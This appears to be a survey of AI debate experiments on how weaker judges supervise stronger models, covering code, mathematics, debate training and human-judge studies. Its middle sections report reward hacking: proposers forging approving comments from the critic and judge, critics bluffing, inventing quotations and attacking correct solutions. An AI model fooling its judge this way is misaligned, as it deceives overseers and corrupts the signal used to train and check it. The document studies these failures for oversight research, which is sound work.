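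Another test with the larger Qwen models shows how much the benefit depends on a weak judge. It reused the same debates but replaced the judge with Qwen3.5-122B, the model that wrote them.

| Judge | Prompt | Consultancy | Debate | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Original | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Original | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 points |
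| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 points (not significant) |

Debate scores barely changed, and the gain shrank because the stronger judge did better without debate. This fits the idea that a critic is useful only if it is more capable than the judge. That condition holds when the judge supervises a stronger model, but the failure with Qwen3-4B suggests that a judge can also be too weak to benefit.

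### Olympiad mathematics

Elasky and colleagues left mathematics out of their May paper because their tests could check only the final answer. In a trial debate about an inequality, the proposer reached the right number by assuming without proof that a certain sequence was optimal, and the critic accepted the assumption. Such tests would have counted this as a success for the critic.

The June post added mathematics anyway, with three datasets of competition problems and improved labels for one of them. The problems were still marked by their final answers. The next table gives macro-F1 for about 720 to 745 problems per pairing. In the "Solution only" column, the judge assessed the proposer's solution without further arguments.

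| Debaters and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

Debate scored higher than consultancy in every row. Its advantage in plain accuracy was 2.5 points for the larger Qwen models and 5.0 points for gpt-oss, both significant. The 1.5-point advantage for the smaller Qwen models was not significant.

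The results are much less favourable to debate when it is compared with showing the judge the solution alone. Full debate did better only with the larger Qwen models, by about 5 points of macro-F1. The two were practically equal with gpt-oss, and debate was 5 points worse with the smaller Qwen models. Consultancy had made all three judges worse than they were with no arguments, because hearing the proposer defend itself led them to accept more wrong answers. Elasky and colleagues count gpt-oss as a success for debate in mathematics, but there debate only undid the harm from consultancy, which a developer could have avoided by not letting the proposer argue at all.

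All the judges in these mathematical debates were models. Kenton and colleagues named a study with human judges as future work, and Elasky and colleagues did not include one. People might avoid the basic arithmetic mistakes that the weakest model judges made, but many would also struggle to follow an olympiad proof. These results are therefore a poor basis for predicting how well human judges would do.

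### Collaboration instead of debate

Jiang and colleagues argue that opposition itself is part of the problem. In their method, disagreement resolution, two models that gave different answers look for the specific claim they disagree on. After each exchange, either model may adopt the other's answer. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and a weaker model then gives a verdict. In the debates used for comparison, neither model could change its answer.

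Disagreement resolution averaged 62.1% and debate 49.2%, so the reported average gain of 12.9% is in percentage points. The 620 multiple-choice questions came from GPQA and two other collections of expert-level questions across many subjects, not from a dedicated mathematics test. Each pair combined two different models, GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4 and GLM-4.6 with Kimi K2 Thinking, rather than copies of one model. The researchers kept only questions that exactly one model in the pair had answered correctly.

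| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always accepting the stronger model's first answer | 64.6% |

Exactly one of the two answers was right, so choosing between them at random would have been correct half the time. Debate did no better than that, which makes debate an easy baseline to beat. Double consultancy beat debate by 7.8 points, which suggests that letting the models argue with each other made the judge's task harder. Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy by only 5.1 points, and accepting the stronger model's answer would have been more accurate than either.

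The advantage over debate also varied, from 4.3 points on average with GPT-4o and Claude to 21.3 with GLM and Kimi. In another test with GPT-4o and Claude, disagreement resolution helped the weakest judges, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, one of the judges, accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. Finding the correct answer therefore depended almost entirely on the stronger models. Jiang and colleagues assume that these models reason honestly, and warn that they can agree on a wrong answer. When that happened, the judge rarely caught the error.

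## What happens when a model is trained by debate on mathematics?

The experiments on code and mathematics described so far prompted models to debate without training them. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters, but only to defend assigned answers. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment on competition mathematics that tested whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

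The accuracy of the model's own solutions peaked about two percentage points higher with debate training than with training without a critic. It then stayed near that peak, whereas without a critic it fell as the model learned to fool the judge. This result depended on a tight word limit for the critic. Without the limit, the critic also learned to fool the judge.

### The training loop

The same version of Gemini 2.5 Flash played both the proposer and the critic, so training it in one role also affected the other. The problems came from a private dataset that resembles the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong secondary-school students. Each problem has a final answer that a program can check. The model trained on half of the problems and was tested on the other half, the validation set.

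The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model whose weights never changed. It solved 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The debating model started slightly below that accuracy and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model was supervising a stronger one.

For each problem, the proposer reasons privately and then writes a solution. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique. The judge then votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The proposer and critic split a fixed reward in proportion to the votes, so any gain for the critic is a loss for the proposer.

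The software trains one turn at a time, either the solution or the critique. When it picks the critique, the model writes one solution, which stays fixed, and then several critiques of it. If four critiques leave the proposer with six, six, five and one of the eight votes, the critic's rewards are 0.25, 0.25, 0.375 and 0.875, and critiques like the fourth become more likely. When the software picks the solution, the model writes several solutions, and each gets its own critique and verdict. About half of each batch trains the proposer and half trains the critic. The critic loses reward if its critique exceeds 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, but it can reason privately at any length.

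The answer key plays no part in these rewards. Kenton and colleagues used it only to measure what the training had done.

The study compared debate with two other ways of training the same model. In the one-sided baseline, the judge reads the proposer's solution and votes without hearing a critic. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the judge and checks the final answer against the answer key. RLVR serves as an approximate ceiling, since a judge can hardly give a better training signal than the correct answers.

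### How to tell that a judge has been fooled

A rising reward can mean that the model is solving more problems or that it is getting better at fooling the judge. To tell these apart, Kenton and colleagues tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Let TP be the number of right answers the judge accepts, FN the right answers it rejects, TN the wrong answers it rejects, and FP the wrong answers it accepts. Then

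MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores 0. The next table applies the formula to an invented set of 100 solutions, of which 75 are right.

| | Right answers accepted (of 75) | Wrong answers accepted (of 25) | Proposer's average reward | Judge accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
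| Before training | 70 | 10 | 0.80 | 85% | 0.58 |
| Proposer has learned to fool the judge | 74 | 22 | 0.96 | 77% | 0.24 |
| Critic has learned to fool the judge | 40 | 5 | 0.45 | 60% | 0.29 |

For the first row, the MCC is (70 × 15 − 10 × 5)/√(80 × 75 × 25 × 20) = 1,000/1,732 ≈ 0.58. The proposer's reward rises when the proposer fools the judge and falls when the critic fools the judge, but the MCC falls in both cases, so Kenton and colleagues treated a falling MCC as their sign of reward hacking.

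### A small gain that lasted

Each run's accuracy on the validation problems changes as training goes on. The table gives the peak for each method.

| Training method | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| One-sided baseline | 72.6% |
| Debate | 74.7% |
| Known answers (ceiling) | 77.3% |

Using the unrounded figures, training on the known answers beat the baseline by 4.67 points and training by debate beat it by 2.11, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap.

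That percentage is uncertain because the ceiling comes from a single run, while the baseline figure pools three runs and the debate figure four, with different word limits or prompts. If the true ceiling were at the lower end of its 95% interval, 75.85%, the same gain would be about 66% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% probability that debate's peak is really higher, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

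They consider it more important that accuracy stayed close to its peak with debate. In the baseline, accuracy rose, peaked and then declined while the reward kept climbing. With debate, the reward rose more slowly and the judge's MCC held up for much longer. The difference matters most when nobody knows the answers. A developer with an answer key could save copies of the model during training and keep the best one. Without a key, the developer would have only the reward to go by, and in the baseline would choose the latest copy even though it solves fewer problems than an earlier one.

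Part of debate's stability may come from slower training. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. This gave the debating model less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps. A baseline trained at the same reduced rate would be a cleaner comparison. But slow training does not easily explain why accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through the run and stayed level until the end. In matches between proposers and critics from slightly different stages of training, the critic improved over roughly the first 25% of the run and the proposer until about 40%, after which neither made consistent progress. The researchers saw no clear sign of the cycle that Irving and colleagues had feared, in which debaters forget how to expose lies and then start lying again.

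### What a model learns without a critic

The one-sided proposer learned to write as though the judge or an absent critic had already approved its solution. It did this in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. It also adopted an authoritative tone, took unjustified shortcuts, and declared some problems flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

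In one example, a boss puts letters 1 to 9 on a pile in order, at various times of day, and a secretary always types the top one. The secretary has finished letter 8 by lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The proposer counted the sets of letters from 1 to 7 that might remain, 2⁷ = 128, and assumed that letter 9 would come next. But letter 9 could arrive at any point in the afternoon, or the secretary could have typed it before lunch, so the correct answer is 704. The proposer then added comments to its solution, written as if by the critic and the judge, that approved the reasoning. The real judge repeated the argument and accepted it.

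Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found an even wider gap between approval and accuracy in a small model. Qwen3-4B answered grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset, judged its own answers without an answer key, and trained on pairs of accepted and rejected answers. Zhou calls this self-play, although no copies compete and there is no critic. After two rounds, the judge's approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy stayed at about 20% in all three repetitions. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that matched the key, approval did not inflate and accuracy rose by three points, so the judge's reward had caused the inflation.

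Accuracy was this low because Zhou told the model to answer briefly and turned off its reasoning. The gap between approval and accuracy cannot exceed the share of wrong answers. The judge can therefore overstate success by up to 80 points at 20% accuracy, but by at most about 27 at the Google DeepMind baseline's peak of 72.6%. This makes Zhou's result an extreme case. When a Gemma model went through the same procedure five times, approval inflated in only three of the runs.

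Zhou also found a way to protect the judge without a critic. A judge told to recompute each answer still accepted 72% of the wrong ones, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before using the proposer's. This works only if the judge can solve the problems itself. Qwen3-4B could solve 93% of these when it reasoned, whereas a smaller judge did slightly worse on programming problems when it had to commit to an answer first. The method therefore helps little in supervising a model that can solve problems the judge cannot. Zhou describes debate as a separate mechanism and did not test it.

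### What the critic contributed, and how it misbehaved

With a critic present, the proposer did not develop the same tricks, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed. Some critiques helped the judge find a real error, as debate is intended to do. In one minimisation problem, the proposer derived a lower bound of about 3.62 for the sum of three positive numbers and calculated its answer as if the sum could reach that bound. The critic replied that the cubic equation whose roots are the three numbers has only one real root at that value, so no such numbers exist. The judge worked through the algebra, confirmed the point and rejected the answer. In another debate, the critic raised an unfounded objection to a correct solution about geometric sequences, and the judge checked and dismissed it.

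The critic also learned to quibble over wording, for example by asking whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but later it rarely did, because it earned reward only when the judge rejected the solution. This happened whether its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions or to present the strongest evidence against them.

Without a word limit, this incentive led to much longer critiques in preliminary runs, and the critic won on almost every problem because the judge tended to favour whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report in their blog post that accuracy then collapsed. One likely reason is that a proposer that always loses gets the same reward for right and wrong answers, so it has nothing to learn from. The critic also has a built-in advantage because it can adapt its attack to a finished solution, while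 the proposer has to anticipate every possible attack.

Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless something restrains the players. In this experiment, limiting critiques to 150 words or fewer was enough, although critics allowed 150 words used more bold text and emphatic language than those allowed fewer. But the limit works partly by weakening the critiques that are supposed to protect the judge, since a short critique may leave no room to explain a subtle mistake, and subtle mistakes matter most on the hardest problems.

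The researchers also tested whether the critic could tell right solutions from wrong ones better than it could convey to the judge. They froze the proposer and used the answer key to train only the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The condition Elasky and colleagues proposed, that the critic can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge, is therefore not enough if the critic's arguments don't change the judge's verdict. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge either kept its initial verdict or voted too erratically for the critic to learn which arguments worked.

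Simpler changes to the baseline did not stop the hacking. Asking the judge to pick the better of two solutions made it worse, because the judge often preferred a solution for reasons other than correctness. Making the proposer write in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made accuracy fall faster after the peak.

### A weaker judge and a dishonest prompt

The standard judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems, so it did not depend entirely on the debate. To make it more dependent, Kenton and colleagues turned off its reasoning and limited its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. They also added a rebuttal, in which the proposer answers the critique before the judge votes.

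With this weakened judge, the baseline did worst, debate with only a critique did better, and debate with a rebuttal did best, both in how well the MCC stayed high and in accuracy. With a rebuttal, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate under the standard judge. Preliminary runs with the standard judge had shown no benefit from a rebuttal, probably because a single critique already kept that judge reliable. Earlier experiments with fixed models also found little benefit from later turns, so the runs with the weakened judge are some of the best evidence that a reply can help.

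The arguments were poor. When arguing before the weakened judge, the critic relied on bluffs, making up quotations and falsely claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. Its valid criticisms mostly concerned copying mistakes. In rebuttals, the proposer wrote in capitals and accused the critic of misconduct. The judge's verdicts still improved, which suggests that a rebuttal can counteract some of a critic's bluffs even if neither side argues honestly.

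In other runs, a prompt told the proposer to give a wrong answer and hide the mistake. The model complied at first, though it sometimes revealed this with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer." With further training it ignored the prompt, solved the problems normally, and reached about the same peak accuracy as in the earlier runs. The baseline recovered too, so the recovery was due mostly to the reward rather than the critic. Debate still reached a higher peak than the baseline and kept the judge more reliable.

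By contrast, a critic told to mislead the weakened judge continued to invent errors. The judge's verdicts got worse, although the proposer's accuracy improved about as much as it did with an ordinary critic. Kenton and colleagues call these tests mild. The model has no reason beyond the prompt to behave as instructed, so training can easily override the instruction. A dishonest aim acquired during earlier training might last longer.

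### Easier problems and worse verdicts

A similar experiment from 2026 used MATH, an older and easier collection of competition problems. As in the Google DeepMind study, one model played both roles, a fixed judge supplied the reward, and the experiment compared debate with a one-sided baseline and with training on known answers. With a weak judge, the proposer became more accurate than in the one-sided baseline but less accurate than with known answers. The judge's verdicts, however, became much worse.

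The critic had learned to attack every solution in harsh language, whether or not it contained a mistake. In debates with four turns, it first said that the solution seemed correct, then denounced it in its final statement, when the proposer could no longer answer. As a result, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened with a stronger judge, but to a lesser degree.

| | AIME-like problems | MATH |
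|---|---|---|
| Debating model | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B, or the debating model itself |
| Room to improve at the start | Considerable | Little, without a cap on output |
| Limit on the critic | 50 to 150 visible words | 768 tokens per response |
| Runs | Three baseline, four debate, one ceiling | One random seed for the published curves |
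| Proposer's accuracy | Higher peak than the baseline, then stable | Higher than the baseline with the weak judge |
| Judge's verdicts | Stayed reliable for longer than in the baseline | Rejected more correct answers over time |

The MATH result is weaker evidence that debate improves answers, because another random seed could have changed the order of the curves. The researchers had also put more work into the prompts for debate than for the baseline. When the debating model served as its own judge, the methods gave similar accuracy, so debate's advantage appeared only with the weak judge.

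The proposer could improve while the judge got worse because the proposer needs only a reward that favours right answers over wrong ones. Suppose the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones before training, but only 20% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones afterwards. The trained judge's verdicts are unreliable because it rejects four out of five correct solutions. But a right answer is four times as likely as a wrong one to earn a reward, so the proposer still benefits from solving the problem correctly.

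Kenton and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems and judge most of the solutions, and they think this is why its trainers capped each response at 768 tokens. When most solutions are right, a critic has few mistakes to find, and its main way to increase its reward is to get the judge to reject correct solutions. On the AIME-like problems, more than a quarter of the solutions were wrong even at peak accuracy, so a critic could often win by finding an error. The short word limit and a judge that could solve many of the problems also reduced the reward for bluffing.

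The experiments also emphasise different measurements. The Google DeepMind team stresses reduced hacking because its baseline proposer fooled the judge into accepting wrong answers, and a restrained critic prevented that. In the MATH experiment, the critic fooled the judge into rejecting right answers. The judge also rejected right answers in DeepMind's preliminary runs without a word limit. The experiments suggest that adding a critic protects the judge from the proposer, but that the critic must then be kept from misleading the judge itself.

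### Selecting good arguments instead of training

In 2026, researchers at Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection as a cheaper substitute for training. They sampled many solutions from a fixed model and measured how often the solutions that did best in debate were correct. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique, or about 52,500 responses at a cost of roughly $500. The main judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" without reasoning, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the score.

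The researchers could then vary how hard each side was trying without generating anything new. Rank the *N* solutions so that the highest score has rank *N*. If someone draws *n* of them at random, with replacement, and keeps the best, the solution with rank *k* comes out on top with probability

(*k*/*N*)ⁿ − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)ⁿ.

With 50 solutions and ten draws, the top-ranked solution is selected with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. More draws shift probability toward the solutions the judge scores highest, much as training would. For the critic, the ranking is reversed because its goal is the lowest score.

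A critic might change which solution is selected. In a hypothetical case, the judge scores a wrong solution 0.9 and a right one 0.8 without seeing any criticism, so the wrong one is selected. If the critic's best attacks lower the scores to 0.2 and 0.7 respectively, the right one is selected instead.

The experiment covered 28 problems that Sonnet usually failed, including programming tasks, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and theorems to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each proof. Selecting solutions that the judge rated highly raised accuracy on the puzzles by about 20 points. It lowered accuracy on the programming tasks, even as the judge's approval rose. Adding a critic reduced this mismatch and generally improved accuracy.

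Rebuttals helped further on the programming tasks and the puzzles but hurt on the Lean proofs, where the judge approved more proofs and fewer of the selected ones were correct. One possible reason is that disputes about Lean are often about whether a command really finishes a proof, which a judge cannot settle without running the proof checker. Giving the proposer more thinking tokens worked better than debate on the Lean proofs, but not on the other two tasks.

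Choosing the critic's strongest attacks or the strongest rebuttals gave no clear gain over using ordinary ones. In a follow-up comment on the post, one of the researchers reported that averaging the judge's score over many ordinary critiques helped a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming tasks with rebuttals. Much of the benefit may therefore come from having several critiques rather than from competition.

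One programming example shows why a more damaging critique may not be a better one. The task was to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer guessed a formula that happened to fit the sample case. For a star with two arms of one step each, the formula gives 6. In a weak critique, the critic also got 6 and called the match accidental, and the judge gave the proposer a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic got 4 for the same star, and the judge's estimate dropped to zero.

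Both critiques got the arithmetic wrong. The first step always reaches one tip. Each attempt to reach the other tip then takes two steps and succeeds half the time, which adds four steps on average, so the correct value is 5. The formula does fail on this star, so the judge was right to reject it, but the counterexample that persuaded the judge contained a wrong number.

Arcadia Alignment's result on critics conflicts with the Google DeepMind experiment. Kenton and colleagues found there that training with a fixed critic did no better than the baseline, or worse, and concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. Both findings are preliminary, because Arcadia Alignment's estimates were too noisy to detect small gains from a stronger critic, and Kenton and colleagues mention their trials with fixed critics only briefly.

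Unlike training, selection also picks the best response to each problem separately, so the proposer never learns a trick on one problem and uses it on the next. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems better than skill at mathematics did. A proposer in training could therefore discover a fixed critic's blind spot and exploit it across problems, which selection from a fixed model would not reveal.

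## Does debate correct judges who start with wrong beliefs?

People judging a claim about masks or vaccines usually begin with an opinion, unlike people judging questions about a hidden story. Two teams have tested people on factual claims before and after debates, and in both experiments people were right more often afterwards. But people gave up wrong answers about as often after hearing a single advocate assigned to one side as they did after a debate. Debate did better mainly because fewer people abandoned right answers.

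### Why starting beliefs matter

Suppose 70 of 100 judges are right about a claim before a debate and 72 are right afterwards. The final accuracy of 72% doesn't show what the debate did. It may have changed very few answers, or it may have corrected 20 judges and misled 18. A separate group that answers without help would show the starting accuracy of 70%, but researchers have to ask the same judges before and after the debate to count how many it corrected and how many it misled.

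A dishonest debater can also exploit judges' beliefs. Training rewards whatever wins, so a debater whose judges distrust health officials could learn to present the false answer as the one officials want to hide. Critics trained on mathematics learned to exploit a model judge in a similar way. Sensible general views don't fully protect a judge, because someone who rightly believes that masks work may reject the true claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical ones.

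### Claims about COVID-19 and the climate

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) selected judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people on the recruitment site Prolific and kept 68, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed 121 claims from a dataset whose creators had checked each claim against scientific articles. GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources, played the debaters and the assigned consultant. Each session lasted three rounds, and the judge could ask questions.

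The next table covers 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The counts in its last two columns follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Judges | Format | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% | 36 of 83 | 20 of 149 |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% | 35 of 83 | 52 of 144 |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% | 38 of 82 | 23 of 134 |
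| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% | 44 of 90 | 33 of 131 |

Overall, judges were right 70.1% of the time after a debate and 60.0% after a consultancy (*p* < 0.01). Rahman and colleagues emphasise that debate's advantage over consultancy was largest among mainstream judges, at 15.2 points. Among sceptics it was 4.7 points and not significant (*p* = 0.2). But debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The advantages differ because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate. Even that contrast may be chance, since it was not significant in a statistical model that tested it directly (*p* = 0.13).

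Debate corrected 45% of judges' wrong initial answers, and consultancy corrected 46%. But judges abandoned only 15% of their right initial answers after a debate, compared with 31% after a consultancy. Mainstream judges were especially easy to mislead, giving up a right answer about 60% of the time when the consultant argued against it. In a debate, an opponent could have pointed out the flaws in the consultant's case.

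Debate also had no clear advantage with judges who began with at least 70% confidence in a wrong answer. They changed their minds in 33% of debates and 42% of consultancies, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The two groups of judges also differed less than you would expect from how they were recruited. Before the debates, sceptics were right 62.0% of the time and mainstream judges 64.2%. Sceptical views about the pandemic evidently did not lead people to the wrong answer on most of these claims, so the experiment is a weak test of debate with judges whose beliefs do lead them to wrong answers.

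Judges chose the right answer in 84% of the sessions where the consultant was assigned to defend it, and in 37% of those where the consultant was assigned the wrong answer. If judges had responded the same way to a consultant that chose its own side, a consultant that chose correctly on about 70% of claims would have made them as accurate as debate did.

Judges' confidence matched their accuracy better after debates than after consultancies. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 for a right verdict, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always reporting 50% would score 0.25, so judges' confidence was slightly informative after debates but misleading after consultancies.

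The version published at the NeurIPS conference adds claims about climate change. In it, Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two topics. The 10-point advantage was on COVID-19 claims, so the advantage on climate claims seems to have been smaller.

### Unfamiliar science

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Maria Victoria Carro and colleagues chose ten topics that most people know little about, such as exascale computing and lab-grown embryo models. Participants first picked one of two general statements, for example that supersonic aircraft exist or that nobody has built a reliable one. They then picked one of two narrower statements, read a debate about them, and picked again. In one pair about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic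 passenger flights, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable.

Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words and no source text to quote. Each also had to argue in line with the general statement on its side. In the supersonic debate, for example, the honest debater could bring up Concorde, while the liar had to maintain that no reliable supersonic airliner existed. This rule probably made some lies easier to expose. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, so nobody could learn from earlier ones.

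| Format | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 | 4 of 38 |
| Assigned consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 | 18 of 41 |

The gain after debate was statistically significant (*p* = 0.028), and consultancy produced no gain. As with the COVID-19 claims, debate did not correct a larger share of wrong answers than consultancy (35% against 41%), but it led far fewer people to abandon right ones (11% against 44%).

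The debate group started below chance, which exaggerates its gain, because a group with mostly wrong answers tends to improve even if people change their minds at random. A quarter of the group changed their answer. If right and wrong answers had been equally likely to change, accuracy would have risen by about 4 percentage points. It rose by 16, so random changes don't explain most of the gain. But the final accuracy of 57.6% is not significantly better than chance for a group of this size.

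Other groups in the same study provide better evidence. Another 232 people read debates of the same kind and gave a verdict before discussing it. Combined with the original 92, they make a sample of 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48.5%, close to chance, to 58.6%. By a rough calculation, a rise of this size is very unlikely to be luck. People do seem to judge such questions better after a debate, but by about 10 points rather than 16.

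Whether debate beats consultancy is less certain. Carro and colleagues report no direct test between the two with human judges, and a significant gain in one group alongside no gain in the other does not establish a difference. Final accuracy was 57.6% with debate and 48.8% with consultancy, a 9-point gap that could easily be chance in groups this small (*p* ≈ 0.24 by a rough calculation). Comparing the changes in accuracy instead gives *p* ≈ 0.03, but that comparison favors debate because the debate group started with low accuracy.

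Among people who had picked the false general statement, debate also left more than half with the wrong answer to the narrower question, although their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%. That improvement was the largest of any group in the single-judge experiments, but it was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

In another condition, 89 people read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, which was not significantly above chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related questions, because this group did about as well as the one that answered the debated question. But the margin of error on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the result is also consistent with no carry-over.

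Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale without making them more accurate. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68, and people's confidence after a debate was a fairly useful guide to whether their verdicts were right. Verdicts with a confidence of at least 75 were right 74% of the time.

### Trust in the model itself

A judge can also be biased toward the model rather than toward a view of the topic. If people know that a system is usually right and have seen its answer, they may accept that answer whatever they read next. Recchia and colleagues studied this problem in three ways, only one of which involved debate.

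Recchia and colleagues began with transcripts from the 2022 experiment by Bowman's team, in which people who could chat with a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On questions of factual knowledge, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6), and those who sent none did best. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. A nurse who did this on a general quiz would beat the model by correcting its mistakes about medicine, but she would miss its mistakes about law. The strategy therefore fails once the model knows more than its supervisor about every subject.

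In a preliminary experiment, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 before answering hard questions, and half of them also read a one-turn debate, with one model-written argument for each answer. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who only chatted with it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model, and those who also read the debate were right 73% of the time. Even with a short debate, people did no better than if they had accepted the model's answer.

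In the main experiment, people had more time and better sources but no opposing arguments. The 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from the invented language Lojban. For each question, they stated their confidence, read an answer from GPT-4, and researched the question online for about 20 minutes. The researchers had told them that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and 75% were correct. Half of the participants also received six suggestions from GPT-4 on how to check its answer.

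The suggestions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73% of the time, and those who didn't were right 74% of the time (*p* = 0.19). The two other planned comparisons, both based on confidence, also showed no significant difference. In the first wave of recruits, people with suggestions did slightly worse. Neither group beat the 75% they could have scored by accepting every answer.

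Research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though less so than when it was right. Several participants said they had found nothing to contradict the model and took this as confirmation. For the twelve questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 39% of its suggestions likely to lead a layperson toward the right answer.

Recchia and colleagues stress that these null results are not evidence against debates with several turns. If anything, the results illustrate what a critic is supposed to do, since the participants needed someone to show them the contradicting evidence. Still, the researchers knew of no published test with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant in which any protocol had beaten open consultancy. The experiments by Rahman's and Carro's teams are not such tests, because their consultants argued for assigned answers.

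### Can models stand in for human judges?

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight models. The next table shows how often each was right when its prompt assigned it no belief.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% (significant gain) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
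| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% (significant loss) |

The larger models already knew most of the answers, so debate could add little. The small ones lost accuracy mainly because they favoured whichever argument came first. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83.3% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma's figures were 67.7% and 27.3%. These losses show that a judge can be too weak to use a debate at all, but they are poor evidence that lies are persuasive. The smallest judge in Elasky and colleagues' experiments on code also seems to have been too weak.

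Carro and colleagues prompted some model judges to hold the false general belief so that they would start out wrong. After debates, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2%, but GPT-5.2 fell from 16.7% to 5.6% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 13.1% to 8.1%. People who really held the false belief had improved from 20.0% to 44.4%. The prompt instructed the models to answer from their assigned viewpoint, but also to revise it if the debate gave strong reasons. A model that kept its answer may only have been following the first instruction.

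Rahman and colleagues were more optimistic about having models role-play human judges. They gave GPT-4o the age, politics, COVID-19 beliefs and other characteristics of their human judges. With these personas, GPT-4o was right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they did not. People were right after 70.1% of debates, and GPT-4o without a persona after 69.8%. Debaters who knew the judge's beliefs did not exploit them to any visible effect, though nobody had trained them to.

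Despite their higher accuracy, the personas are not good substitutes for people. After debates, a persona's verdict matched that of the person it imitated 66% of the time. Two unrelated judges with the same accuracies would agree on about 61% of claims because both are usually right. The personas therefore reproduced very little of what distinguishes one human judge from another, including their individual mistakes.

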